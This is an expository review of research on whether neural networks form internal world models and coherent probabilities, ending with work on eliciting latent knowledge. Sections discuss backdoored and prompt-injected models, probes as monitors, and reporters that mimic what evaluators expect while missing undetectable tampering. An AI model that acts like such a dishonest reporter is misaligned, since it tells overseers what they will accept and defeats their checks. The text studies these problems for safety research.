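Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of places. Its representation of the streets proved inadequate only when detours forced it off its usual routes. A probe could recover the network's current location 91 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an untrained network, so the probe results gave little indication of this failure.

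Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not follow a real one. Even the network trained on random walks produced routes that implied physically impossible streets, some of which would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map of Manhattan, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the impossible streets.

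The compression score is very strict, though. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and gave the pair a zero if they found a single disagreement. With 50 turns per continuation, that is 1,500 checks per pair. If disagreements were independent and affected one turn in 2,000, a network would fail on slightly more than half the pairs. The score of 0.50 for the network trained on random walks is thus compatible with a nearly complete map, and that network also performed well on detours.

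Another objection is that the latent state behind these data includes more than the state in the test. In the data with altered street lengths, the route so far is evidence about the traffic, so an ideal predictor could make different predictions after two routes to the same intersection. In tournament Othello, the order of moves may likewise reveal something about the players. A network can therefore get a low compression score for correct inference. The detour results are harder to dismiss, because a reliable map should still work when detours lead to situations that were rare or absent in training, even though cross-entropy gives little or no reward for good predictions there.

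Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it judged five further clues the same way for both sets in only 21 percent of cases. Newer models may do better.

### From orbits to forces

A network can also have an encoding that works for its original task but does not help with related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by retraining networks on small new datasets. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines what the network learns from the new data, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations.

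For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, its copies should give the same label to two move orders that lead to the same board, and often different labels to different boards. The researchers scored both properties from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Pretraining transformers to predict Othello moves left the score for equal boards at 0.70 and lowered the score for different boards from 0.84 to 0.62. The copies tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, as expected if next-move training rewarded distinguishing boards only when their legal moves differ.

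In their physics experiment, a transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, this force is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers also used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. A simple model that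 received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law.

A planet's orbit does not determine the force on it, because the planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so a light planet and a heavy one follow the same path around a fixed sun. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem. When they tested the direction and relative size of forces, they rescaled the forces in each sequence, which removes the planet's mass. When they tested absolute sizes, they included two known forces from each test system in the training data. A version with two bodies of similar mass also led to a wrong formula.

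Another objection is that the network may encode the planet's state as something other than position and velocity. Given the sun's mass, the size, shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit and its place on that orbit contain the same information. If the network encodes these instead, force is a more complicated function of what it encodes, and further training might fail to find it. The experiment shows that predicting orbits did not make Newton's law easy to learn, but the network may still have a compact encoding of each orbit.

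The Othello result has a similar limitation. A random label for each board depends on all 64 squares, which makes it much harder to learn than the owner of a single square. The network can therefore encode the board accurately, as the probes and edits suggest, and still fail to generalise by board from 100 examples. The scores still have practical value, because networks with better scores learned practical functions of the board more easily, such as which colour has more discs. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires researchers to propose a world model, so it cannot discover what a network uses instead.

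### Probes for described scenes

Researchers have no complete list of hidden states to compare with a language model's activations, but they can write short texts about a small scene and look for its contents in the activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used stories about beakers of coloured liquid, which gave each beaker's initial contents and then described changes. For each beaker, a probe averaged the activations at the words that gave its initial contents and used the average to choose among possible final contents. Li, Hopkins and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the activations encode the state of the scene, at least weakly.

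*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested what language models predict in simple procedural texts, rather than what a probe can decode. The results suggested that the models either did not capture the state of the scene or did not use it. This illustrates how a decodable variable may tell us little about behaviour.

To describe a scene, a network has to represent both the things in it and how they are related. If Ana lives in Peru and Tom lives in Ghana, the activations have to connect each person to the right country. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which read individual words from the activations and combine them into statements such as "Ana lives in Peru". They found a part of the activation space where words that belong together have similar activations. Probes trained on simple template sentences also worked on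 short stories and Spanish translations. The method requires a fixed list of possible properties, so it cannot read arbitrary facts.

Feng and colleagues also studied models that gave answers contradicting the text, because of gender bias, instructions hidden in the prompt, or a backdoor, which is a trigger planted during training. The decoded statements remained faithful to the text. This makes such probes promising as monitors, but it also means that the encoded scene did not determine the answer in those cases. (Probes for truth raise further problems, because they have to work without a list of correct statements.)

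Later work suggests that language models may not form a single summary of the scene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects are moved between seven boxes. Probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the model's activations at the last token. The information may still be available, because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens when a question names a box. A search for one complete belief state at the end of a text may therefore fail even if the model answers questions about the scene correctly.

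It is also hard to tell whether a probe has found a variable that produced the text or only something correlated with it. To address this, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) starts from an explicit causal model of the data and tests whether the network represents that model's latent variables. It reports evidence that language models trained on navigation in a synthetic grid world represent these variables. The researchers knew the causal model exactly in this setting.

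### Facts scattered across training documents

A fact that affects many training documents can become part of the weights, unlike a scene described in a prompt. Suppose that several documents each give the distance from an unnamed city to a different known city, so that no single document reveals where the unnamed city is. A distance of 340 kilometres from London leaves a circle of possible locations, the distance from Madrid narrows these to at most two, and the distance from Berlin identifies the right one.

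In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on data of this kind. After training on distances alone, a model could name the unknown city as Paris and answer other questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. Models trained on individual coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes define the function. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures.

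These results go beyond decoding, because the inferred fact helps the model answer kinds of questions that were absent from the fine-tuning data. We would expect this if training had raised the probability of one shared hypothesis, such as "the city is Paris". In 2025, however, Wang, Engels and colleagues found that in many such cases fine-tuning had in effect added a constant vector to the activations, which pushed the model towards a concept it already had. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same result. If the model already connects Paris with its distances from other cities, its language and its food, strengthening that one concept improves the answers about all of them. The outcome resembles Bayesian updating over existing concepts, but gradient descent can produce it without calculating a posterior, as with the models trained on insecure code.

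### One shared state or many partial predictors

If predictions depend on one shared state, changing the encoding of a single fact should change every prediction that depends on that fact. Othello-GPT trained on random games comes closest to this. Editing its encoding of one disc changes which moves it predicts are legal across the board, even in impossible positions, and it almost always predicts the same legal continuations after different move orders that lead to the same board. The scattered-fact experiments also fit a shared variable, since the model can use one inferred city to answer several kinds of questions.

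The taxi network trained on shortest routes, the tournament version of Othello-GPT and the orbit network are better described as collections of partial predictors. Each did well on its usual task but badly after a modest change. The two versions of Othello-GPT have the same architecture, so training data seem to matter a great deal. Random games include many unusual boards, most of which are missing from expert games, so tracking the state helps more in predicting their moves. There were also far more random games, so variety may not be the only cause.

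Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that ordinary training tends to produce partial predictors. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks often split a single concept into disconnected, redundant pieces (fracture), and these pieces interfere with functions that should be independent of them (entanglement). A fractured network might, for example, track tampering with the vault's camera separately for each kind of tool, and so miss tampering done with a new kind.

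*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning: The Fractured Entangled Representation Hypothesis* (2025) compares networks that each generate one picture, which makes it possible to display what every hidden neuron computes as an image. Some networks came from an open-ended evolutionary process, and others were trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had orderly internal parts and the trained ones did not. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis as a claim that two representations can agree on all observed data and still differ when someone intervenes on them.

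However, the experiment is weak evidence about large models, because a network that draws only one picture gains nothing from reusing its parts, while a language model has to predict many texts that depend on the same facts. Othello-GPT also shows that both descriptions can be partly right. Its neurons detect the same kind of pattern separately in different places, which looks fractured, but together they support a single representation of the board that researchers can read and edit.

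Experiments on Othello and taxi routes cannot show whether such a state represents a full posterior distribution. In Othello, for example, the moves determine the board exactly, so the correct posterior gives one board probability 1, and an encoding of that board can't be distinguished from a posterior over boards. The experiments on hidden Markov models did vary the uncertainty, but with only a few hidden states. Leaving some moves out of the record of an Othello game would add uncertainty to a task with many states, because a network would then have to spread its probability over several possible boards.

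## Whether a model's answers fit one joint distribution

If a network's predictions all depend on one shared state, its answers to related questions should be coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution could have produced them all. Researchers can test the answers for coherence without examining the network's internals, and often without knowing the truth.

### Coherent strings, incoherent facts

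An autoregressive language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, assigns coherent probabilities to text by construction, even before training. The chain rule turns its next-token probabilities into a probability for every string, and these add up to one as long as generation ends with probability one.

Two questions about the same fact are different strings. Suppose a user asks a model whether a diamond is in a vault and, in a separate conversation, whether it is missing. The two probabilities of "yes" depend on different prompts, so the chain rule does not require them to add up to one. If both are 0.7, the model's distribution over strings is still coherent, but no distribution over the state of the vault could assign both probabilities.

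Better training on text would not necessarily remove such conflicts. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example in which two equally prolific authors write the training set. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 80 percent of the texts in one style, and the second wrote 80 percent of those in another. A model with the lowest possible cross-entropy then affirms the claim with probability 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. This is correct inference about who is writing. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true, so a user who wants to know whether it is true gets conflicting answers. Cross-entropy does not penalise the conflict because it scores each text in its own context, without comparing answers across contexts.

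### Masked language models

Masked language models, such as Google's BERT (2018), learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. They give a conditional distribution for each gap, and these distributions may not fit any joint distribution, even one over strings.

Take a two-word phrase whose first word is "hot" or "iced" and whose second is "tea" or "coffee". Suppose a model fills the first gap with "hot" with probability 0.8 before "tea" and 0.5 before "coffee", but fills the second gap with "tea" with probability 0.5 after either word. In a joint distribution, the odds ratio

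p(hot, tea) × p(iced, coffee) / [p(hot, coffee) × p(iced, tea)]

has a single value, which either set of conditionals is enough to calculate. Here the first set gives 4 and the second gives 1, so no joint distribution fits both. In 2022, Young and You reported that such conflicts are common in masked models of many sizes.

An autoregressive model's sentence probabilities determine a consistent distribution over the words that could fill any gap. The probability of a given word is the probability of the sentence with that word in the gap, divided by the total probability of the sentence with each possible word. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) points out that instructing the model to fill the gap may give a different distribution, because the model is then choosing a response instead of continuing a text.

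### Probable sentences and probable facts

Wagner and Abend mainly argue that the probability of a sentence being written differs from the probability that it is true. They cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones. Similarly, if a tenth of the population thinks the Earth is flat, a good model of what people write may give that claim a substantial probability, whatever the scientific evidence.

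Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. A model completing a report of a toss should reflect how people write about coins, and people may tend to mention heads. A model asked to predict the toss is right most often if it always answers "heads", so its ideal probability for that word is 1. A model asked for the chance of heads should answer 70 percent. The same accurate belief about the coin can produce all three outputs. Wagner and Abend therefore consider it a category error to call the model that always predicts heads overconfident because of its token probabilities, and they recommend asking models to state probabilities explicitly.

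Their argument identifies a better target, but models may still miss it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were much less well calibrated than the probabilities of the answer letters. Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poor, but they think further training can correct this.

Contradictory answers to a repeated question are also weak evidence of incoherence. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) shows a conversation in which ChatGPT contradicted itself about who wrote Federalist No. 52, an 18th-century political essay. But a model with coherent probabilities of 0.6 for James Madison and 0.4 for Alexander Hamilton will also name each of them some of the time.

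### The reversal curse

A joint distribution over names N and descriptions D treats the two directions of a relation alike, since Bayes' rule gives

p(N | D) / p(N) = p(D | N) / p(D).

If a name makes a description 500 times as probable as it would otherwise be, the description must make the name 500 times as probable too.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on facts stated in one order could not answer questions that reversed it, a failure they called the reversal curse. They invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", and wrote 30 paraphrases of each, with the name always before the description or always after it. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 and other models on these texts. When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model was right 50.0 percent of the time for facts with the name first and 96.7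 percent for facts with the description first. When the question reversed the order, its accuracy was 0.0 and 0.1 percent, respectively. The model did not give the right name a higher probability than a random one.

The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given a parent it had correctly named and asked for the child, it was right only 33 percent of the time. Training to protect people's privacy might explain part of that difference, but it cannot explain the failure with invented names.

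Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the failure comes from what they learn from training text. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts influence a model's output, and found that texts with the two parts of a fact in the opposite order had almost no influence. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues reduced the problem by also training on reversed text. LLaDA, a 2025 language model that learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, completed lines of Chinese poetry almost as well backwards as forwards. Masked training can help with reversal, but it does not guarantee that the model's conditional distributions fit one joint distribution.

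The reversal curse is stronger evidence against a joint distribution over facts than conflicting answers to two phrasings, because the token probabilities did not reflect the reversed fact at all. However, the experiment used facts that appeared in only one order, while ordinary training text states many well-known facts in both orders.

### Complements and conjunctions

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested stated probabilities against identities that hold for any events A and B, such as

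P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

They found that language models violated such identities systematically, in ways that resembled people's errors.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The 60 scenarios came from areas such as business, health and everyday life. For 14 models, the two answers added up to more than 100 percent, by an average of 4.2 to 16.6 points depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they fell short of 100 percent by 5.1 and 7.7 points. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly and the discrepancy disappeared.

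Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100 percent as optimism and one below 100 percent as pessimism. But a model that assigns 70 percent to success and 45 percent to failure has the same total as one that assigns 45 percent to success and 70 percent to failure. The total alone therefore cannot show which outcome a model favours, though the result is good evidence of incoherence.

Post-training lowered the totals in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised them in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Conjunctions were less of a problem, with five models giving "A and B" a higher probability than A in at most 10 percent of cases.

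### The law of total probability

The most direct test of reasoning about hidden variables comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, a single-author preprint. If a hidden variable z influences an event X, the law of total probability requires

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z).

In one test item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's record of past reports, and the hidden variable is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

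Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so a model could not adjust one answer to match another. He then compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the value implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half.

Other items involved faults in machines or claims made up of several linked statements. Some items gave every number, while others used only words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persisted from those that appeared only in some wordings.

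| Model | Mean gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

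The persistent gap is a root-mean-square value from a subset of the items, so it can exceed the mean gap. Its confidence interval excludes zero for DeepSeek, Gemini, Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol, though GPT-6.1 Sol's gap is much smaller. Gemini and GLM have the same mean gap, but GLM's comes mostly from unstable answers, so averaging over several wordings would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remains however the question is worded. The persistent gaps also differed from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers would not remove them.

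On synthetic items that gave every number, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for linked claims described only in words, at 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini. Small gaps on the numerical items do not show that a model draws on one joint distribution, because two correct calculations agree even if they are done independently.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are 0.6 apart, at least one must be at least 0.3 from the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the right answer, although it does not show which estimate to trust. The estimate calculated through the hidden variable was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model.

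The gap was no smaller on average when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another. However, the estimates of persistent gaps come from only 57 items, and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

### Dutch books

The size of a gap depends on which identity a researcher tests. A more general measure comes from treating a model's probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit, and Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that such a set exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

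Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a model that forecast the next day's return on a share. It gave one range of returns a probability of 0.4, the adjacent range 0.3833, and the two ranges combined 0.8167. A bettor can buy a bet on each separate range for a total of 0.7833 and sell a bet on the combined range for 0.8167. If the return falls in either range, the bettor collects 1 and pays out 1. Otherwise no bet pays. The bettor keeps 0.0334 either way, or 0.0111 for each unit staked. The forecast is also 0.0111 from coherence, in the sense that raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that amount would make them coherent.

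Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about 14 such events for each of 100 combinations of share and date, with each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

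Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Even mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent had an effect, and mentioning a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent had one of the largest effects. If such a number pulls every answer towards 70 percent, the probabilities of an event and its complement will add up to more than one. Random variation was not the main cause, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs.

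Coherence is useful even if nobody bets, because making incoherent probabilities coherent can reduce their error. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.4. Changing these to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the total squared error from 0.20 to 0.18 if the claim is true, and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is false. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to show that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always reduces the total squared error, though individual answers can still get worse. When applied to an untrained model's answers, this correction raised accuracy by 8.5 points on pairs of a claim and its negation but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases.

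Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal, and Dragonevskiy has tried this on small models. He fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and penalised it for the profit a bettor could make from negations or from differences between question formats. Coherence on negations improved greatly, but in two of the four runs this made the model less accurate. A model can be coherent but useless if, for example, it gives every claim a probability of 0.5.

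He then added a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts. Over ten runs, the typical incoherence on negations fell from 0.237 before training to 0.0015, and the profit across formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy penalty alone did not reduce the conflicts across formats, so the betting penalty seems to have caused that improvement. The method was less stable with a 7-billion-weight model, and one of four runs collapsed on facts. All the tests used sentences built from templates, so they do not show whether the method works on ordinary text.

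### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building a system around a posterior over statements. Their design, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, an AI safety non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. The design relies on the distinction between what people write and what is true.

Before training, a separate process would rewrite most texts as records of who claimed what. The system would then treat "a guard wrote that the diamond is in the vault" as an observation and "the diamond is in the vault" as a hidden variable whose truth it has to infer.

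A network called the Predictor estimates the probability of any statement given others. It can do this directly or with an Explainer, which generates hidden statements that might account for the evidence. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements and averages over them. The two estimates should match by the law of total probability, and the training objective penalises any mismatch. Potash designed his test to measure how closely existing models meet this requirement without such training.

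The training never rewards the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would therefore give the Predictor no incentive to choose answers that bring about particular outcomes. They prove an upper bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, multiplied by a factor for how much training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small but do not measure them.

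The proposal specifies what the rewriting process must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also assumes that the hidden variable named "x is true" will come to represent the truth of x, because a fact in the world explains many reports at once. This is plausible when independent sources observe the same thing. But if all the guards rely on the same camera, a variable that tracks the picture on the screen explains their reports equally well. Its probabilities could be perfectly coherent, so a penalty for inconsistency would not correct the mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe this assumption as a premise that needs empirical testing.

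### Encoding or readout

A network may have a joint distribution even if its answers are incoherent, because the step from internal belief to answer may distort the belief. Suppose a model's activations hold the correct probability of 0.947 that the diamond is in the vault, but a tendency to agree adds 1 to the log-odds of any statement the model is asked about. The model then gives a probability of 0.980 that the diamond is there and 0.131 that it is missing. These add up to 1.11, although the underlying belief is coherent.

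A single correction would fix this model, but the gaps in the models Potash tested varied from item to item. Either the distortion depends on the question, or these models form a separate estimate for each question. Final answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events in one prompt. This shows that the model can apply the rules of probability, but it may do so by adjusting each new number to fit those it has already written. Andrews and Sarkar caution that a model's responses may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

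The fault can also lie in how researchers read the answers. In one of Dragonevskiy's formats, one answer option's label began with the same token as the Russian word for "true". This inverted the recorded answers, so he had to discard the first run.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes on the activations of 12 models instead of using the models' written answers. For pairs of statements P and x, the probes estimated the probabilities that P, x and the conditional "Given x, P" were each true, false or neither. These estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but they were close. The median adjustment needed to make them coherent was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

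This could mean that the activations are more coherent than the answers, but some of that coherence may come from the probes. The researchers trained them on labels that followed the logical rules for conditionals, so a probe that reproduced the labels well would give nearly coherent estimates even if the network stored each statement separately. Conversations in which users challenged the models' answers give better evidence that the estimates reflect something in the models. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that the probes rated equally probable. In 83 percent of the combinations of model and subject, the beliefs that depended more on which other statements were assumed also shifted more when challenged.

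Probably no system can be exactly coherent over a large set of facts, because checking coherence is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general method is known. A language model could instead hold many small distributions, each roughly coherent about its own subject. To test whether two answers come from the same distribution, researchers could edit the encoding of a single fact, as Ehrlich and colleagues did with beliefs in small networks. If editing the encoding of a diamond's location changed the answers to "Is it there?", "Is it missing?" and "Was there a theft?" by the amounts Bayes' rule requires, the three answers would depend on a common belief, even if each wording distorted it differently.

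## Getting a model to report what it encodes

Even if a predictor holds a posterior over hidden variables, including whether a thief will tamper with the vault's camera, people still need a reporter to turn its activations into an answer about the diamond. In the simplest design Christiano and colleagues consider, the reporter is an additional output of the predictor and learns from cases where people supply the right answers.

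### Two reporters with the same training loss

People can supply answers only when they are sure of them. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine a weak AI system running the vault during training, so the people labelling the videos can follow what happens. The weak system sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

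This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's posterior into the variables that people use. The human simulator uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
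|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No |
| The thief tampers with the camera clumsily | No | No |
| The thief tampers in a way nobody can detect | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases that people can label correctly, it has no examples of the last kind. Both reporters then have the same loss, and adding more examples of the first three kinds cannot separate them.

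Label errors favour the human simulator over the direct translator when the simulator can predict them. Suppose undetectable tampering occurs in 10 of 1,000 training cases, and the labellers record the diamond as present each time. The human simulator can predict all 1,000 labels. A direct translator that is 99 percent confident in each answer has a log loss of 0.01 nats on each of the other 990 cases and 4.6 nats on each of these ten, or 56 nats in total. In the Bayesian account of training, its prior probability would have to be e^56 times the human simulator's for the two to be equally probable after training. With ten times as many examples and the same error rate, the factor would be e^560. If labellers instead press the wrong button at random in 1 percent of cases, both reporters have the same loss from these errors because neither can predict them.

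### Different variables

The mismatch between the predictor's variables and human concepts may also make a direct translator harder to learn. If the predictor with one variable for every position in space divides a 10 by 10 by 3 metre vault into cubic millimetres, the translator would have to check 300 billion variables to establish that the diamond is nowhere in the vault. The human simulator can start from a video frame with perhaps a million pixels. If training favours functions that are simple or quick to compute, this difference makes it less likely to produce the translator.

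The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to train an honest reporter. Its announcement described mismatches between the predictor's model of the world and a human's that had defeated earlier proposals. The predictor's model might be arbitrarily larger, and a single variable in the human's model might depend on a large part of it. A reporter that simulates a human might also finish predicting the person's mistaken belief before the predictor had computed the truth, so limiting computing time would not reliably exclude such a reporter. The announcement added that better data would probably not be enough, and that the loss would need a term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

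In the discussion below the announcement, one participant suggested training the predictor itself to use concepts that people can interpret. Another replied that this could make its predictions worse, which would put developers who did it at a disadvantage to those who did not. Changing the reporter's training would cost less. If training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's training cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's.

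Nobody knows how severe the mismatch will be in practice. If the world favours some variables over others, as Wentworth argues, a predictor may well have a compact variable for something as ordinary as a diamond. The mismatch is more likely to matter for concepts that people define loosely, or for parts of the world they do not yet understand.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) sets out the problem mathematically and shows that it arises even without a mismatch. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added decision nodes, where an agent chooses a value, and utility nodes, which give the reward. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before choosing, and arrows into a utility node show what the reward depends on.

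In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report that gives the temperature, the rainfall and the wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements but does not appear in the report. They call a variable latent for an agent at a given decision if no arrow runs directly from the variable to that decision, so a variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846. Training a reporter depends on which variables are latent for the people asking the questions. If they cannot observe the sunshine, no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward, and they can reward an answer only for agreeing with what they infer.

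The definition of honesty requires two models, the true model of the environment and the agent's own model of it. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model:

P_agent(Y = answer | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y | observations) for every possible value y.

An honest answer can therefore be false. If an agent knows the vault's rates of theft and tampering, its honest answer is that the diamond is there whenever the image shows it. That answer is wrong one time in nineteen. The definition covers only best guesses, so a "yes" counts as honest whether the agent's probability is 0.947 or 0.999, although a guard would want to know which.

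During training, an evaluator rewards whichever answer matches its own best guess. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator will accept. This generalises the idea of a human simulator. One theorem formalises the argument about label errors. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, then, under some technical conditions, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.

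The main theorem assumes perfect feedback during training. Its proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator's verdict. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the evaluator is always right. If the evaluator would be wrong in a situation that training does not cover, such as undetectable tampering, an agent that perfectly pursues the second goal will repeat the mistake there. That agent still earns full reward in training, so a training strategy that does not distinguish between the agents that do best in training may produce it.

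Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as showing that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The proof supports this only for strategies they call indifferent, meaning that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of the agents that do best. This assumption supplies much of the conclusion, because the proof then only has to show that one of these agents is dishonest.

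Experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed that real training methods are more likely to find some functions than others that fit the data equally well. A method that produced an honest agent in 999 of 1,000 runs would be compatible with the theorem. If developers could prove that their method always favored honest agents, it would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. Nobody has such a proof, and the argument about the amount of computation required suggests that training could favor dishonest agents instead.

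The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a network's internals. Two agents that behave identically in training can have different activations, so a penalty on the activations could distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback but do not propose a particular method. They assume that the agent and the developers share a set of variables, so a full solution would also have to handle cases where their variables differ.

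### Consistency instead of labels

A reporter trained on human answers may learn human errors, so one alternative is to train it without any answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, which few other features of a language model's activations should satisfy.

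The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two copies, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". They record the model's activations for both. From each copy's activations they subtract the average for all copies with the same ending, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each copy a probability of being true, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

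[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

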